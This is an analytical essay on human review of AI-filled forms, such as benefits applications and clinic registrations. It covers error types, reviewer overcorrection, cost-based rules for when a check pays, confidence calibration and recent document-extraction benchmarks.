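# Human review of AI-filled forms and other low-stakes AI outputs

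## What an auto-populated form is and how people check one

An auto-populated form is one in which software fills in some or all of the fields before a person sees it. In web design, *Understanding SC 3.3.7 Redundant Entry (Level A)*, a guide from the web standards body W3C, uses the term more narrowly for a site that carries forward what a user has already entered, such as an address, so that they don't have to type it again. AI systems go well beyond this by reading values from photographs, working out values from other records, and writing passages of text. A person then has to check the result before it takes effect.

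For example, a caseworker in a county benefits office might be helping a client apply for food assistance. The caseworker photographs the client's payslip. Software reads the employer's name and gross pay from the image, enters them in the application alongside the name, date of birth and address the county already has, and displays the filled-in form. The caseworker looks it over, corrects what seems wrong, and submits it.

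Both parts of this scene exist, but in separate tools. Nava, a public benefit corporation that builds software for American government agencies, has released DocumentAI, which extracts data from documents such as pay stubs, and a form-filling assistant, which completes applications from client data already on file. *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers' service delivery* (Route Fifty, 2026) reports that about a dozen staff at the Riverside County Children and Families Commission were using the assistant early in 2026. By August, Nava (2026) had finished that pilot, in which caseworkers filled in applications with real families. DocumentAI is at an earlier stage. In September, Nava (2026) had just begun to pilot it with 10% of the users of Maryland's OneApp and hoped to expand it statewide by December.

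### The path of a value

Suppose the payslip prints gross pay of $1,240 for two weeks. That number passes through several steps before it affects anyone. Esteban and Fenton (2023), writing for the US Department of Labor, list the parts of a system for handling claimants' documents: an uploader, a processor that resizes and converts the image, a security check, storage, extraction of the text into structured data, tagging, and routing to the right staff. An early fault, such as a crease across a digit or a resized image that blurs the decimal point, looks much the same at the end as an error in extracting the text.

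The software then has to enter the number in the application's field for monthly income. Someone paid every two weeks gets 26 payslips a year, so the right entry is 1,240 × 26 ÷ 12, or about $2,687. Software that treats the payslip as one of two in the month will enter $2,480, which also looks like a monthly income.

After submission, the agency uses the value to decide whether the household qualifies and for how much, and keeps it in the case record. The next application may well draw on that record, in which case a wrong value that a caseworker accepted today becomes the trusted source for a field next year.

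A person can step in at several points in this process, most of which are visible in the Riverside assistant. Before filling anything in, the software scans the form and lists the information it lacks, so the caseworker and client can find the missing medical record at the start. Nava's *How to adapt agentic AI for caseworkers* describes how the software may pause for confirmation when it lacks information it should not guess, such as a Social Security number or an income. The user can press "Stop" or "Take control" at any time while it runs. At the end, it shows a summary of every field, with the source of each value labeled. It cannot submit the application because Nava deliberately left that step to the caseworker and client, although the software could have done it.

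People can also correct a value after submission, but by then they have to find and correct every copy of it. Code for America's *Shoulder to Shoulder*, an account of work on a benefits case management system, describes caseworkers who spent an hour on a single case, tracking each household member's details on a sheet of paper to check that they matched everywhere they appeared.

### Four ways to fill a field, and how each goes wrong

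The simplest way to fill in a field is lookup, in which the software copies a value from an existing record. Its typical error is a stale value. In the system that Code for America studied, a client who moved and updated the address online changed it only for the primary account, and everyone else in the household kept the old one. A stale value matches its source, so visual checking, which means comparing a filled-in value with its source by eye, will always pass it. Only someone who knows that the family has moved can catch the error.

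When an AI extracts a value from a document, the typical error is a misreading, such as entering $1,240 as $1,740. Visual checking works well here because the reviewer can compare the form with the document and see the mismatch.

In inference, the software works out a value from other facts, or which field a fact belongs in. The typical error is misplacement, where a true fact is used to answer a question it doesn't settle. Nava's *How to scope and define human-centered agentic AI tools* describes a real case in which the assistant found a client's mailing address on file and therefore answered "No" to the question "Homeless?". Caseworkers flagged the assumption as wrong, since people without a home can still have somewhere to collect post. Entering a payslip's two-week total as monthly income is a similar mistake. A reviewer who only compares digits will miss it, because the paper and the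 screen both show 1,240, and catching it takes some knowledge of what the field is for.

The last way software fills in a form is generation, where it composes the content itself. For example, a language model might draft a paragraph on why the household needs help. The draft may contain an invented detail or leave out something that matters. To catch an invented detail, the reviewer has to look for a source and fail to find one, which takes longer than confirming a source that exists. I would guess that omissions are even harder for most readers to catch, because nothing on the screen points to what is missing.

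These are hard to tell apart in practice. A language model reading a payslip with a smudged digit may fill in a likely one, so that a generated value looks like an extracted one. This is a good reason to show reviewers where each value came from. Nava's assistant distinguishes values it pulled directly from a record from values it inferred, and gives a reason for the inference. If a form says "Homeless? No", a note that the answer is based on a mailing address would give an experienced caseworker most of what she needs to check it.

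### How much people check

The strictest arrangement is human-in-the-loop review in its usual sense, where a person must approve or correct every item before it takes effect. This gives reviewers a chance to catch every wrong value, but they may not check each one carefully. Nava warns that software that asks for approval too often leads to "rubber stamping", where tired caseworkers accept its suggestions by default.

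Under exception review, people check only the outputs that a rule or a low confidence score has flagged. A confidence score is the system's own estimate of the probability that a value is right. As an example of a rule, Nava's assistant can flag an application for pregnancy-related support from a man over 70. Covered California, the state's health insurance marketplace, automates most of its document verification and sends complex or ambiguous cases to staff, according to Google Cloud's press release *Covered California Partners with Google Public Sector to Use AI* (2026). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a version in which denials, unusual cases and anything below a set confidence threshold go to a person. *Six Weeks to Launch*, a Civic Tech Chat podcast episode about DocumentAI, points out that "confidence does not mean accuracy", and the weakness of exception review is that nobody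 checks a wrong value if it breaks no rule and has a high confidence score.

The purpose of sample review is instead to estimate the error rate across all outputs, so people check only a random share of them. If reviewers draw 200 forms out of 10,000 and find 6 with errors, they can estimate that about 300 of the 10,000 contain errors, but they have corrected only those 6.

An office can also monitor aggregate figures without opening individual forms. It might track the share of applications that the agency denies, the average income that applicants report, or the number of edits per form. Nava counts how often caseworkers press "Stop" or "Take control" as a signal of trust and accuracy. A sudden jump in a figure suggests that something has broken, but an error present from the first day causes no jump.

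An office can combine these, and official frameworks make similar distinctions under other names. For example, AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* distinguishes between approval of each decision, real-time monitoring, and wider control over how an organisation uses a system.

### Who does the checking

Who reviews the form also matters a great deal. The person the form is about knows whether she has moved, changed jobs or developed an allergy, and has the strongest reason to care, but she may not know whether "income" on this form means pay before or after tax. A clerk, such as the caseworker in the opening example, knows what the fields mean and can compare them with the documents, but knows about the client's life only from the client and the file. A professional who signs the form, such as a doctor or an accountant, can judge whether a value makes sense and takes formal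 responsibility for it, but someone else may have prepared the form from documents the professional never saw.

The client is the best person to check for a stale address, the clerk for a misread payslip, and the doctor for an implausible dose. The Riverside arrangement helps because the client and caseworker sit together and can check different things. Under this arrangement, as Nava points out, the caseworker is responsible for what the software does, but the client lives with the consequences.

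### What is at stake in a field

The stakes of an output are the loss that follows if it is wrong and nobody corrects it. That loss depends on how severe the harm is, whether anyone can reverse it, what the value is later used for, and who bears the harm. Harm to people outside the office is easy to undercount. An office that considers only its own losses will treat a wrong income figure as rework, while the household may go short of food for a month or face a demand to repay money it has already spent.

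Consider four fields that could all appear on one routine clinic registration form.

| Field | If the value is wrong | Can anyone reverse it? | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter preference | An unwanted email, or a missed one | Yes, with a click | The recipient, barely |
| Phone number | A missed call about an appointment or a test result; a stranger may hear private news | The number, yes; the delay or disclosure, no | The patient, and sometimes the stranger |
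| Bank account number | A refund goes to someone else | Sometimes, with effort and delay | The patient until the clinic recovers or replaces the money |
| Allergies | A clinician may prescribe a drug that harms the patient | The entry, yes; the injury, perhaps not | The patient |

The stakes in a form vary from field to field and depend on how each field is used. A phone number matters very little if only a marketing department will ever dial it, but much more if a hospital relies on it to report an urgent result or a bank sends login codes to it. A field's use can also change after the review, when another department starts using the record. Calling the whole form "low-stakes" would therefore be a mistake, and so would treating all of it as dangerous, since the reviewer would then spend as much care on the newsletter field as on the allergy field.

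Web standards partly address this. W3C's *Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)* covers pages that create legal commitments or financial transactions, or that change stored data under the user's control. Such pages must do at least one of three things: make submissions reversible, check entries for errors and let the user correct them, or let the user review and confirm everything before finalizing the submission. W3C's *Understanding Success Criterion 3.3.6* extends this requirement to every page that requires a user to submit information, but only at the standard's strictest level. Both rules apply to whole pages and submissions, so neither requires a clinic to check the allergy field more carefully than the newsletter box. Reversibility protects people only if somebody notices the error in time to undo it.

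Nava's design advice is closer to the field-by-field view. Nava recommends basing each checkpoint on how much is at stake at that point, with a quick yes or no for some steps and a fuller review for others.

### How a check can fail

A reviewer who looks at a proposed value can fail in two ways. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes them for people who review AI-suggested labels, and its terms apply easily to forms.

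| | Reviewer accepts the value | Reviewer rejects or changes the value |
|---|---|---|
| **The value was right** | Correct acceptance | Overcorrection |
| **The value was wrong** | Undercorrection | Correction, if the new value is right |

Undercorrection gets most of the attention, and the detection rate measures only that, as the share of wrong values a reviewer notices. Overcorrection can do as much damage when the software is mostly right. If 10 of 1,000 values are wrong and a reviewer finds and fixes 8 of them, the detection rate is 80%. But if the reviewer also introduces errors into 1% of the 990 correct values, the forms end up with about 12 errors instead of the original 10.

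Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without weighing the evidence against it. It is one cause of undercorrection, though people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably. A caseworker can also accept a wrong income for reasons unrelated to trust in software, such as an illegible photograph or a misunderstanding of the program's definition of income. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is a distrust of automated decisions that can push a reviewer towards overcorrection.

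Beck and colleagues explain why people may lean towards acceptance with an account from survey research, where coders check one another's work. In this account, people try to spare themselves mental effort, rely on shortcuts such as a first impression, go easier on a source they like or trust, and expect a system's outputs to follow some logic. On a form, the wish to save effort favours acceptance, because accepting a field takes no effort, while changing it means finding the document, typing a new value and perhaps interrupting the client. Nobody can tell from a log of approvals which of these tendencies was at work, if any, because a caseworker who checks forty correct fields against the documents leaves the same record as one who scrolls straight to the approve button.

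## When a check is worth its cost

A check takes staff time, misses some errors and sometimes replaces a correct value with a wrong one. Whether it is worth making depends on how often the software errs and how much harm an error does. Researchers in medical testing and factory inspection worked out this trade-off long before software filled in forms, and their result applies to a single form field with little change.

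### The rule for one field

The software enters a wrong value in the gross pay field of the benefits application with probability p. A reviewer notices and corrects a wrong value with probability d, the detection rate, and spoils a right value with probability f, the overcorrection rate. Each review takes staff time worth c, and a wrong value that goes through causes a loss L. We assume for now that a spoiled value causes the same loss.

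If nobody checks, the expected loss is p × L. If somebody does, the office pays c, and two kinds of wrong value remain: those the reviewer missed, with probability p × (1 − d), and those the reviewer spoiled, with probability (1 − p) × f. The expected cost of checking is therefore c + p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × L. The check pays when this is less than p × L. Subtracting the missed errors from both sides leaves:

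p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × L

On the left is the loss that the check prevents. On the right are the staff time and the loss that the check creates.

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, trace this kind of calculation to Peirce, who in 1884 worked out the average profit from tornado forecasts as the gain from correct warnings minus the loss from false ones. They also subtract the cost and harm of the test itself, which gives the inequality above with a disease in place of a wrong value. They use two separate amounts where the rule above has a single L, because treating a healthy patient rarely does as much harm as treating a sick one does good. Some form fields also need two amounts. For example, missing a real allergy can kill a patient, while adding a false one may only rule out a useful drug. For such a field, the office can use a smaller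 loss in the last term and leave the rest of the rule unchanged.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, turned the same reasoning into two cut-offs. The physician should neither test nor treat when the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing when it is above a "test-treatment" threshold. On a form, treating without testing would correspond to discarding the software's value and typing the field from the document, which makes sense when the software is wrong so often that reading its suggestion wastes time.

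For document fields, Lonkar (2026) proves in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that review beats immediate acceptance when the chance that a value is right falls below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that the field is still wrong after review. This is the same rule, except that r combines the errors reviewers miss with the right values they spoil. Separating the two is useful because better software leaves reviewers fewer errors to miss but more right values to spoil.

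Suppose a check takes ten seconds and the reviewer earns $36 an hour, so each check costs c = $0.10. If the software gets 2% of values wrong, a perfect reviewer breaks even when an uncaught error causes a loss of $0.10 ÷ 0.02 = $5. According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), W. Edwards Deming proposed this criterion for factories in *Out of the Crisis*. Inspection breaks even when the defect rate equals the cost of inspecting one item divided by the cost of letting a defective one through. If all the items are alike, this comparison gives the same result for each, so the cheapest policy is to inspect everything or nothing. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) calls this the all-or-none rule.

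Reviewers miss some errors, and at a detection rate of 70% the break-even loss rises to $0.10 ÷ (0.02 × 0.7), or about $7. If the reviewer also changes 0.5% of correct values to wrong ones, the divisor falls to 0.02 × 0.7 − 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0091, and the break-even loss is about $11. A wrong income figure on a benefits application easily costs more than that, unlike a wrong newsletter preference.

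The break-even rises in proportion to the time the check takes, and ten seconds is short. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a state where experienced caseworkers spent just under five minutes per case checking only the income figures for SNAP, the American food assistance program. Five minutes at the same wage costs $3, which raises the break-even to about $330 if the other numbers don't change. A household underpaid by $60 a month loses more than that in six months, $360 in total.

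### When no stake is high enough

Now suppose the software gets only 0.2% of values wrong, or 2 in every 1,000. The reviewer fixes 1.4 of these on average but makes about 5 correct ones wrong, so the forms end up with 5.6 errors. Raising L makes this worse. If each error costs $1,000, the check wastes ten cents of staff time per field and adds about $3.59 of expected loss.

Solving the inequality for p shows that the check is worthwhile only if p exceeds (f + c/L) ÷ (d + f). As L grows, c/L approaches zero and this threshold falls toward f ÷ (d + f), which is about 0.7% in this example. Below that error rate, the quick check does more harm on the allergy field than on the newsletter field.

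Psychologists have known a version of this problem since 1955, when Meehl and Rosen complained in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that test developers almost never reported base rates. Without them, nobody could tell whether a test produced more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. For AI-filled forms, relying on the base rate means accepting every form. If the software is right 99.8% of the time, a reviewer has to be very accurate to make more correct decisions than that policy would.

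The same office may well have some fields that are worth checking and others that aren't. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested models from four families on the kind of document work that financial firms do. The models made no scored errors when extracting fixed fields from fund documents, but got about 20% of answers wrong when asked whether a closing balance matched a list of transactions. The documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so a real office would probably see higher error rates on both tasks.

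The 0.7% line also depends heavily on f. If reviewers spoil only one right value in 10,000, the line drops to about 0.014%, and checking fairly good software is worthwhile again. An office that measures only how many errors its reviewers catch doesn't know its f, so it can't tell where its own line falls.

It also has to estimate p, and a wrong estimate causes losses. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the worker finds a fixed share of the remaining errors with each extra minute. In this model, a worker who believes the software is ten times more accurate than it is loses up to 6.7 times the average time it takes to find an error, while one who is too suspicious by the same factor loses only 1.4 times that average. Lijo concludes that it is better to err towards suspicion. But the model assumes that every repair is sound, which means f is zero. If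 reviewers sometimes spoil values, extra suspicion does more harm than the model accounts for.

### A better check or more of the same

Offices tend to add a second reader when an error would be serious. Whether this helps depends on what the second reader does. The table compares four arrangements, using assumed detection and overcorrection rates for one reader and treating the two readers' mistakes as independent.

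| Arrangement | d | f | Cost per field | Break-even at p = 2% | Break-even at p = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quick look | 70% | 0.5% | $0.10 | $11 | None |
| Second quick look at the values the first reader accepted | 91% | 1.0% | $0.20 | $24 | None |
| Second quick look at the changes the first reader proposed; both must agree | 49% | 0.0025% | $0.10 | $10 | $105 |
| One careful look against the source | 95% | 0.05% | $0.50 | $27 | $357 |

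The second row is worse than a single look, whatever the stakes, even though it is the natural way to be more careful. Only about 0.6% of the values the first reader accepted are wrong, which is below the 0.7% line, so the second reader introduces more errors than she fixes. In the third row, the second reader looks only at the few values the first reader wants to change. This adds almost nothing to the cost and nearly eliminates overcorrection, but it also lets more of the original errors through.

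A check that clears its break-even may still be the wrong choice, because another check may do better. Böttcher and Felder pick the test with the highest net benefit and find the point where the best choice changes from one test to another. In the table, at an error rate of 2%, the third arrangement is best for stakes of about $10 to $46, and the careful look is best above that. At an error rate of 0.2%, that switch comes near $900. Higher stakes therefore call for more spending per field, provided the money buys a check with a better d and f.

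Assuming that the two readers err independently is a strong assumption. Böttcher and Felder make it too, but warn that real test results may be correlated. In hospitals, it easily fails. In observations described in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most, the second nurse already knew what the first had concluded, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes such checks on the children's wards it covers as "performative at best".

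*Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications when one nurse checked them and 2.12 when two did. If the second nurse spends a minute on each check at $36 an hour, preventing one error costs about $700. That is worth spending to prevent an error in a chemotherapy dose, but not in a vitamin tablet. When a second person checks a form, they should see the field and the document, but not the first reader's verdict.

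Spending longer on a check doesn't help if the check can't detect the error, as when an outdated address on the form matches its source. Asking the client whether she has moved could catch that error and may take five seconds.

Telling reviewers where to look can also help. Chohlas-Wood simulated two kinds of SNAP review. In one, a reviewer searched one part of a case for ten minutes, with a 50% chance of fixing the errors there. In the other, a reviewer spent five minutes on a specific discrepancy that an AI system had flagged, with an 80% chance of fixing a real error. Choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags. That result depends on the assumed times and success rates, which no agency has measured for AI flags.

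A second AI system might do the reviewing instead, which brings c close to zero. The check is then worthwhile only if p × d still exceeds (1 − p) × f. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), pooled AI reviews identified only 56.7% of the errors planted in AI-generated work, by an automated count, and also raised false alarms. Such a reviewer could usefully flag values for a person to check, but letting it change them would be risky.

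### Harms that have no price

The rule rarely requires putting a dollar figure on an allergic reaction, which many people would object to. It gives a break-even figure, and somebody only has to judge whether the harm is worse than that. People can see that a wrong allergy entry is worse than losing $11 without knowing the exact value of a life. Lijo uses the same method for AI tools in general. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every hundred tasks is worth using if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix, and readers can apply their own view of the stakes.

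When the harm from an error, L, is so large that ten cents of staff time is irrelevant, the check is worth doing if reviewers fix more values than they spoil, that is, if p × d is greater than (1 − p) × f. So far, the objection changes only L.

Some people would refuse to trade such harms against staff time at all. Lonkar takes this position for critical fields such as amounts and account identifiers. The owner of the process sets a maximum error rate for each, and a low average error rate in other fields cannot make up for exceeding it. This changes the rule, because the office can now minimize cost only among the arrangements that meet the limit. Suppose a clinic allows 0.1% of allergy entries to be wrong and the software gets 2% wrong. The quick look leaves 1.1% wrong and the careful look 0.15%. Both exceed the limit, so the clinic has to improve the software or ask patients directly.

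A hard limit protects people whose losses would otherwise be hidden by an average, but it still implies a price for preventing errors. If the clinic spends another $0.50 per field to cut its error rate from 0.15% to 0.10%, it has in effect decided that preventing one wrong entry is worth about $1,000.

### Whose loss counts

The office pays for the check, but the applicant usually bears the loss from an error. Suppose a wrong income figure costs the office $20 in rework and the household $400 in missed benefits, and a five-minute check breaks even at a loss of $330. Under the same rule, an office that counts only its own loss (L = $20) will skip the check, while one that also counts the household's (L = $420) will make it.

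L should include the household's loss because the household has no say in how much the office checks. In an ordinary purchase, a customer who wants more care can pay for it or go elsewhere, but an applicant for food assistance can do neither. Staff time is scarce, and five minutes spent on this family's income are five minutes that another family spends waiting. Counting that delay to other applicants is a reason to raise c, but not to leave this family's $400 out of L.

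Governments can try to close the gap by charging the office for its errors. The US federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, while the states decide who gets them. Under a 2025 law that Chohlas-Wood describes, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay at least 5% of the cost of their benefits from October 2027. This could cost some states more than a billion dollars a year, so they now have a strong reason to check.

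But the penalty is a poor measure of the household's loss. In fiscal year 2024, auditors ignored errors of $56 or less, so a family that received $50 too little every month would lose $600 over a year without affecting the state's error rate. The charge also begins abruptly at a 6% error rate, so a state well below that rate saves nothing by correcting one more case, even though that family gains as much as any other. And a state can avoid the charge without improving accuracy. Some have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the program, which would hurt the people who bear the errors.

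### Errors that share a cause

Software errors often come in groups, but the worked example treats errors in different fields as independent. If a program counts every two-week payslip as half a month's pay, it will get the income of everyone paid every two weeks wrong in the same way.

The basic rule depends little on whether errors arrive gradually or all at once. Among 1,000 fields with a 2% error rate, 20 will be wrong on average in either case. The expected cost is also the same if the error rate, the reviewer and the loss per error stay the same, but in practice they often change.

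An average error rate can mislead an office if the rate jumps. Papadakis, a supervisor of inspection technology in manufacturing, points out that Deming's rule assumes a process is continuously monitored and no batches were made while it was out of control. Suppose the software is wrong 0.2% of the time on 99 days out of 100, but an update raises that to 40% on the hundredth. The average is about 0.6%, below the 0.7% line, so an office relying on the average would never use the quick check. On the hundredth day, however, the check saves money whenever an error costs more than about 36 cents. The office needs to apply the rule to the current error rate, which it can learn only by monitoring the software's output, for example through a random sample.

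Grouped errors also make the first detection much more valuable. A caseworker who notices the payslip mistake and reports it may save 500 other households from it, so the benefit of the check is far greater than L. The rule then needs an extra term for the value of what the office learns, which is zero if the caseworker corrects the form without reporting the mistake. With this term, it can be worth checking some fields even when checking all of them would lose money, so the all-or-none result no longer holds.

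The detection rate can also fall, because reviewers may make the same mistake as the software. A reviewer who also treats two weeks' pay as half a month's pay will accept all 500 of those values.

Finally, each error can cause a larger loss when many happen at once. A clinic can sort out one misdirected refund with a phone call. If 5,000 refunds go astray in the same week, patients will wait much longer for their money, and some will miss a rent payment. The clinic should then use a higher value for L, the loss per error.

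### Many small losses

The number of fields doesn't affect whether a check is worth its cost, because both sides of the inequality grow in proportion to it. A large agency may process a million fields a year. With an error rate of 2% and a loss of $3 per error, the errors would cost $60,000. Giving every field the quick look would cost $100,000 in staff time and still leave about $33,000 of errors, so the agency would lose money by checking.

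The same holds when everything is measured in time. Suppose a wrong newsletter preference results in an email that takes the recipient five seconds to delete. A ten-second check with a 70% detection rate would save 0.07 seconds on average, and less once overcorrection is counted. Each check would therefore take more time than it saves, however long the mailing list is.

An error's L, however, includes all the losses it causes the same person. For example, one wrong value might cut a household's benefits every month, or be copied from the record into next year's form.

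Higher volume does strengthen the case for repairing the system, because the office pays for a repair once and every later field benefits. Suppose the office spends $20,000 to improve how the software reads payslip periods, and this halves the error rate from 2% to 1%. At $3 per error, the repair saves $30,000 in the first year if the office processes a million fields, but only $30 if it processes 1,000.

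A repair can also make an existing check obsolete. If an error costs $50, the quick look is clearly worthwhile when 2% of values are wrong. If the repair lowers that to 0.2%, the same look adds errors, and the office should drop it or replace it with a better one. Before that point, the repair may mostly save time. In Lijo's model, reviewers who adjust their effort to the software's true error rate spend less time checking as the software improves, but they still miss an error in the same share of tasks until the software is good enough to leave unchecked.

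Deming likewise wanted factories to improve their processes until they could stop inspecting every item. In the manufacturing examples that Papadakis analyzed, inspecting everything saved money where the criterion called for it, but several of the plants were still doing so after a long time, and he expected them to continue indefinitely. An office that receives creased payslips and blurred photographs may also have to keep checking every form indefinitely.

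## Choosing what to check by confidence score and by random sample

The all-or-none rule ignores differences in how likely each field is to be wrong. Software nearly always reads a typed surname from a clean PDF correctly, but it may misread a handwritten figure on a creased payslip. An office that can identify the risky fields can check those and skip the rest. If it can't, it can at least check some fields at random to estimate how many are wrong. The value of either approach depends on how often the software makes mistakes.

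### How often current systems are wrong

Three benchmarks from 2026 measure how well AI systems read values from documents. *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 models on 1,777 one-page US government forms filled in with invented data. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) uses 370 business documents, including scans and handwriting. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, uses 100 synthetic documents designed to be hard.

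| Benchmark | Model | Values right | Whole documents right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VAREX*, March 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0% | 82.8% |
| *VAREX*, March 2026 | GPT-4o | 94.8% | 64.3% |
| *ExtractBench*, July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 93.6% | – |
| *ExtractBench*, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | – |
| *ExtractBench Pro*, November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 59% |
| *ExtractBench Pro*, November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 61% |

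The July and November figures for values are F1 scores, which penalize missing and surplus values as well as wrong ones.

The government forms are the closest match to a benefits application. The median form has 11 fields. If errors were independent, 98% accuracy per field would leave about 80% of such forms free of errors, close to the 82.8% in the table. The true error rate may be below 2%, because the team estimates that about 1.5% of its answer key is wrong. But these were clean digital forms without handwriting. When the team cut the image resolution to a quarter, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 65.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by less than two percentage points.

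Models differ in which kinds of messy documents they handle badly. In *ExtractBench*, GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.8 on scanned pages (93.4% to 74.2%), but Opus did better on rotated or image-only pages (91.2% to 81.0%). On dense forms, models typically failed by inventing values for blank fields. An average score can also hide poor results on a single field. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested eleven systems on 750 synthetic bank cheques and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very badly on the date.

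The November results are closer to a worst case than to typical performance, because the researchers favored documents that earlier systems had failed on. Their employer also sells LlamaExtract, which came first in the July benchmark and third in the November one, so there is reason for some caution about the rankings.

In the health-economics case study *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure, a mean accuracy of 72.93%. They used the Nested Knowledge platform to extract data from studies of the economic burden of pancreatic cancer, and people compared the results with a table that another team had compiled by hand. They found 13.35% of items incorrect and 7.92% missing. Among cost figures, 25.37% were incorrect. The article appeared in August 2026, but the team first reported the project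 in 2025, and the main text doesn't name the underlying language model.

That makes it a poor guide to what current models can do. Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, had already found 92.4% of answers acceptable and 5.2% false when they ran ChatGPT-4o on 11 trials of exercise programs in May 2024. Much of the gap is probably due to the material. Studies report costs inconsistently, so extracting a cost often means deciding which of several figures belongs in the table.

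Filling in a form adds the problem of putting each value in the right box. *FormGym* (Toles, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that models working from an image of the form did poorly in every scenario, mainly because they couldn't locate the right field. Agents that operated the screen did better, but were slow and expensive. *FormFactory* (2025), a benchmark of 25 web forms, also reports that existing agents fall short. The results in *A Privacy-Preserving Recommender for Filling Web Forms* (2025) look better, with suitable suggestions for 152 of 164 fields on ten websites, but a suitable suggestion may not be true of the person filling in the form. All three papers predate the models at the top of the newer benchmarks.

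An office would notice some failures at once, without a reviewer. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and Kiela, 2026), a separate benchmark with the same name, tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on a financial report with 369 fields to fill, and none returned valid output. Reviewers are needed to catch errors that look like ordinary values. For these, the 2% rate in the earlier worked example seems about right for clean forms and optimistic for poor scans.

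### The reject option

In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow published a rule for deciding which items a recognition machine should pass to a person. The machine gives its most probable answer unless that answer's probability falls below a cut-off. Passing the item to a person instead is called the reject option. If the probabilities are right, no other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of items passed on.

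The office still uses the expected-cost rule to set the cut-off, but now applies it to each value instead of to the average field. If the office ignores overcorrection, reviewing a value is cheaper than leaving it unchecked when the chance that it is wrong exceeds c ÷ (d × L), where c is the cost of a check, d is the detection rate and L is the loss from an error.

If a check costs ten cents and catches 70% of errors, and an error loses $5, the check is worth its cost when the chance of error is above 0.10 ÷ 3.50, or about 2.9%. The office should then send every value below about 97.1% confidence to a caseworker. For a loss of $50, the cut-off rises to about 99.7%, so a value with a 98% score would go to the caseworker only in the $50 field.

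Overcorrection lowers these cut-offs. If reviewers also change 0.5% of correct values to wrong ones, the $50 cut-off drops to about 99.0%. Because of the 0.7% line from the earlier example, the cut-off then can't exceed 99.3%, however large the loss.

Other designs start from a limit on errors instead of a cost. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) describes a system for invoices and advertising order forms in which the operator chooses a maximum error rate for accepted fields. The system then uses documents with known answers to set a cut-off that keeps the error rate within that limit. This suits an office with a hard limit of the kind Lonkar proposes. However, the limit applies only to the average. With a limit of 1%, if nine-tenths of the accepted fields are wrong 0.1% of the time, the remaining tenth can be wrong about 9% of the time. The cost rule would send every field in that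 tenth to a person, even at a loss of $5 per error.

### Testing whether the scores are right

Chow's rule requires true probabilities, but software may give a score of 97% to values that are right only 80% of the time. To test calibration, an office groups fields whose correct values people have established by the software's score, then compares the average score in each group with the share of values the software got right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average of these gaps weighted by group size.

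A low average calibration error can hide serious overconfidence in the highest scores. Suppose 600 fields have an average score of 99.8% but only 98.8% of them are right, while another 400 score 90% and 90% of them are right. The expected calibration error is only 0.6 percentage points, but the top group contains six times as many errors as its scores imply. Nobody will check those fields if reviewers only look at scores below 99.7%.

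Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested three common ways to get a confidence score from a language model, using GPT-4o on invoices. The first uses the probability that the model assigned to the text it wrote, the second asks the model how confident it is, and the third asks for the value five times and counts how often the answers agree. Their calibration errors were 24.5, 16.3 and 7.5 points respectively. None of the scores separated right values from wrong ones well either. A right value scored higher than a wrong one in about 69% to 74% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. At a cut-off of 50%, all three methods would have accepted nearly every field, though about 27% were wrong.

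Kumar then combined 40 signals, including image sharpness and the certainty of the text recognition. The combined score ranked the right value above the wrong one in about 93% of pairs, but its calibration error was still 19.9 points. Recalibration, which adjusts the scores to match observed accuracy while keeping their order, reduced the error to 3.4 points. A score can therefore rank fields well and still lead to a cut-off in the wrong place. These figures are imprecise because the test set held only 267 fields, about 27 for each of the ten groups.

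Newer models may report their confidence more usefully. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 800 receipts, a different task from Kumar's. In pairs of one right and one wrong value, the model gave the right value a higher confidence score about 85% of the time. The model worked from the receipts' text, not their images, and automatic marking counted only 49.0% of its values as right.

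Gurram also tried to keep the error rate among accepted fields below 10%. With the common shortcut of using the same fields to build the score and choose the cut-off, 12.7% of accepted values were wrong. Using separate documents for the two steps lowered this to 9.2%, but the share of fields the system could accept fell from 41.6% to 26.6%. Even with separate documents, the error rate on a larger set of fields exceeded 10% in nearly half of the random splits of the data, because the method controls only the average error rate.

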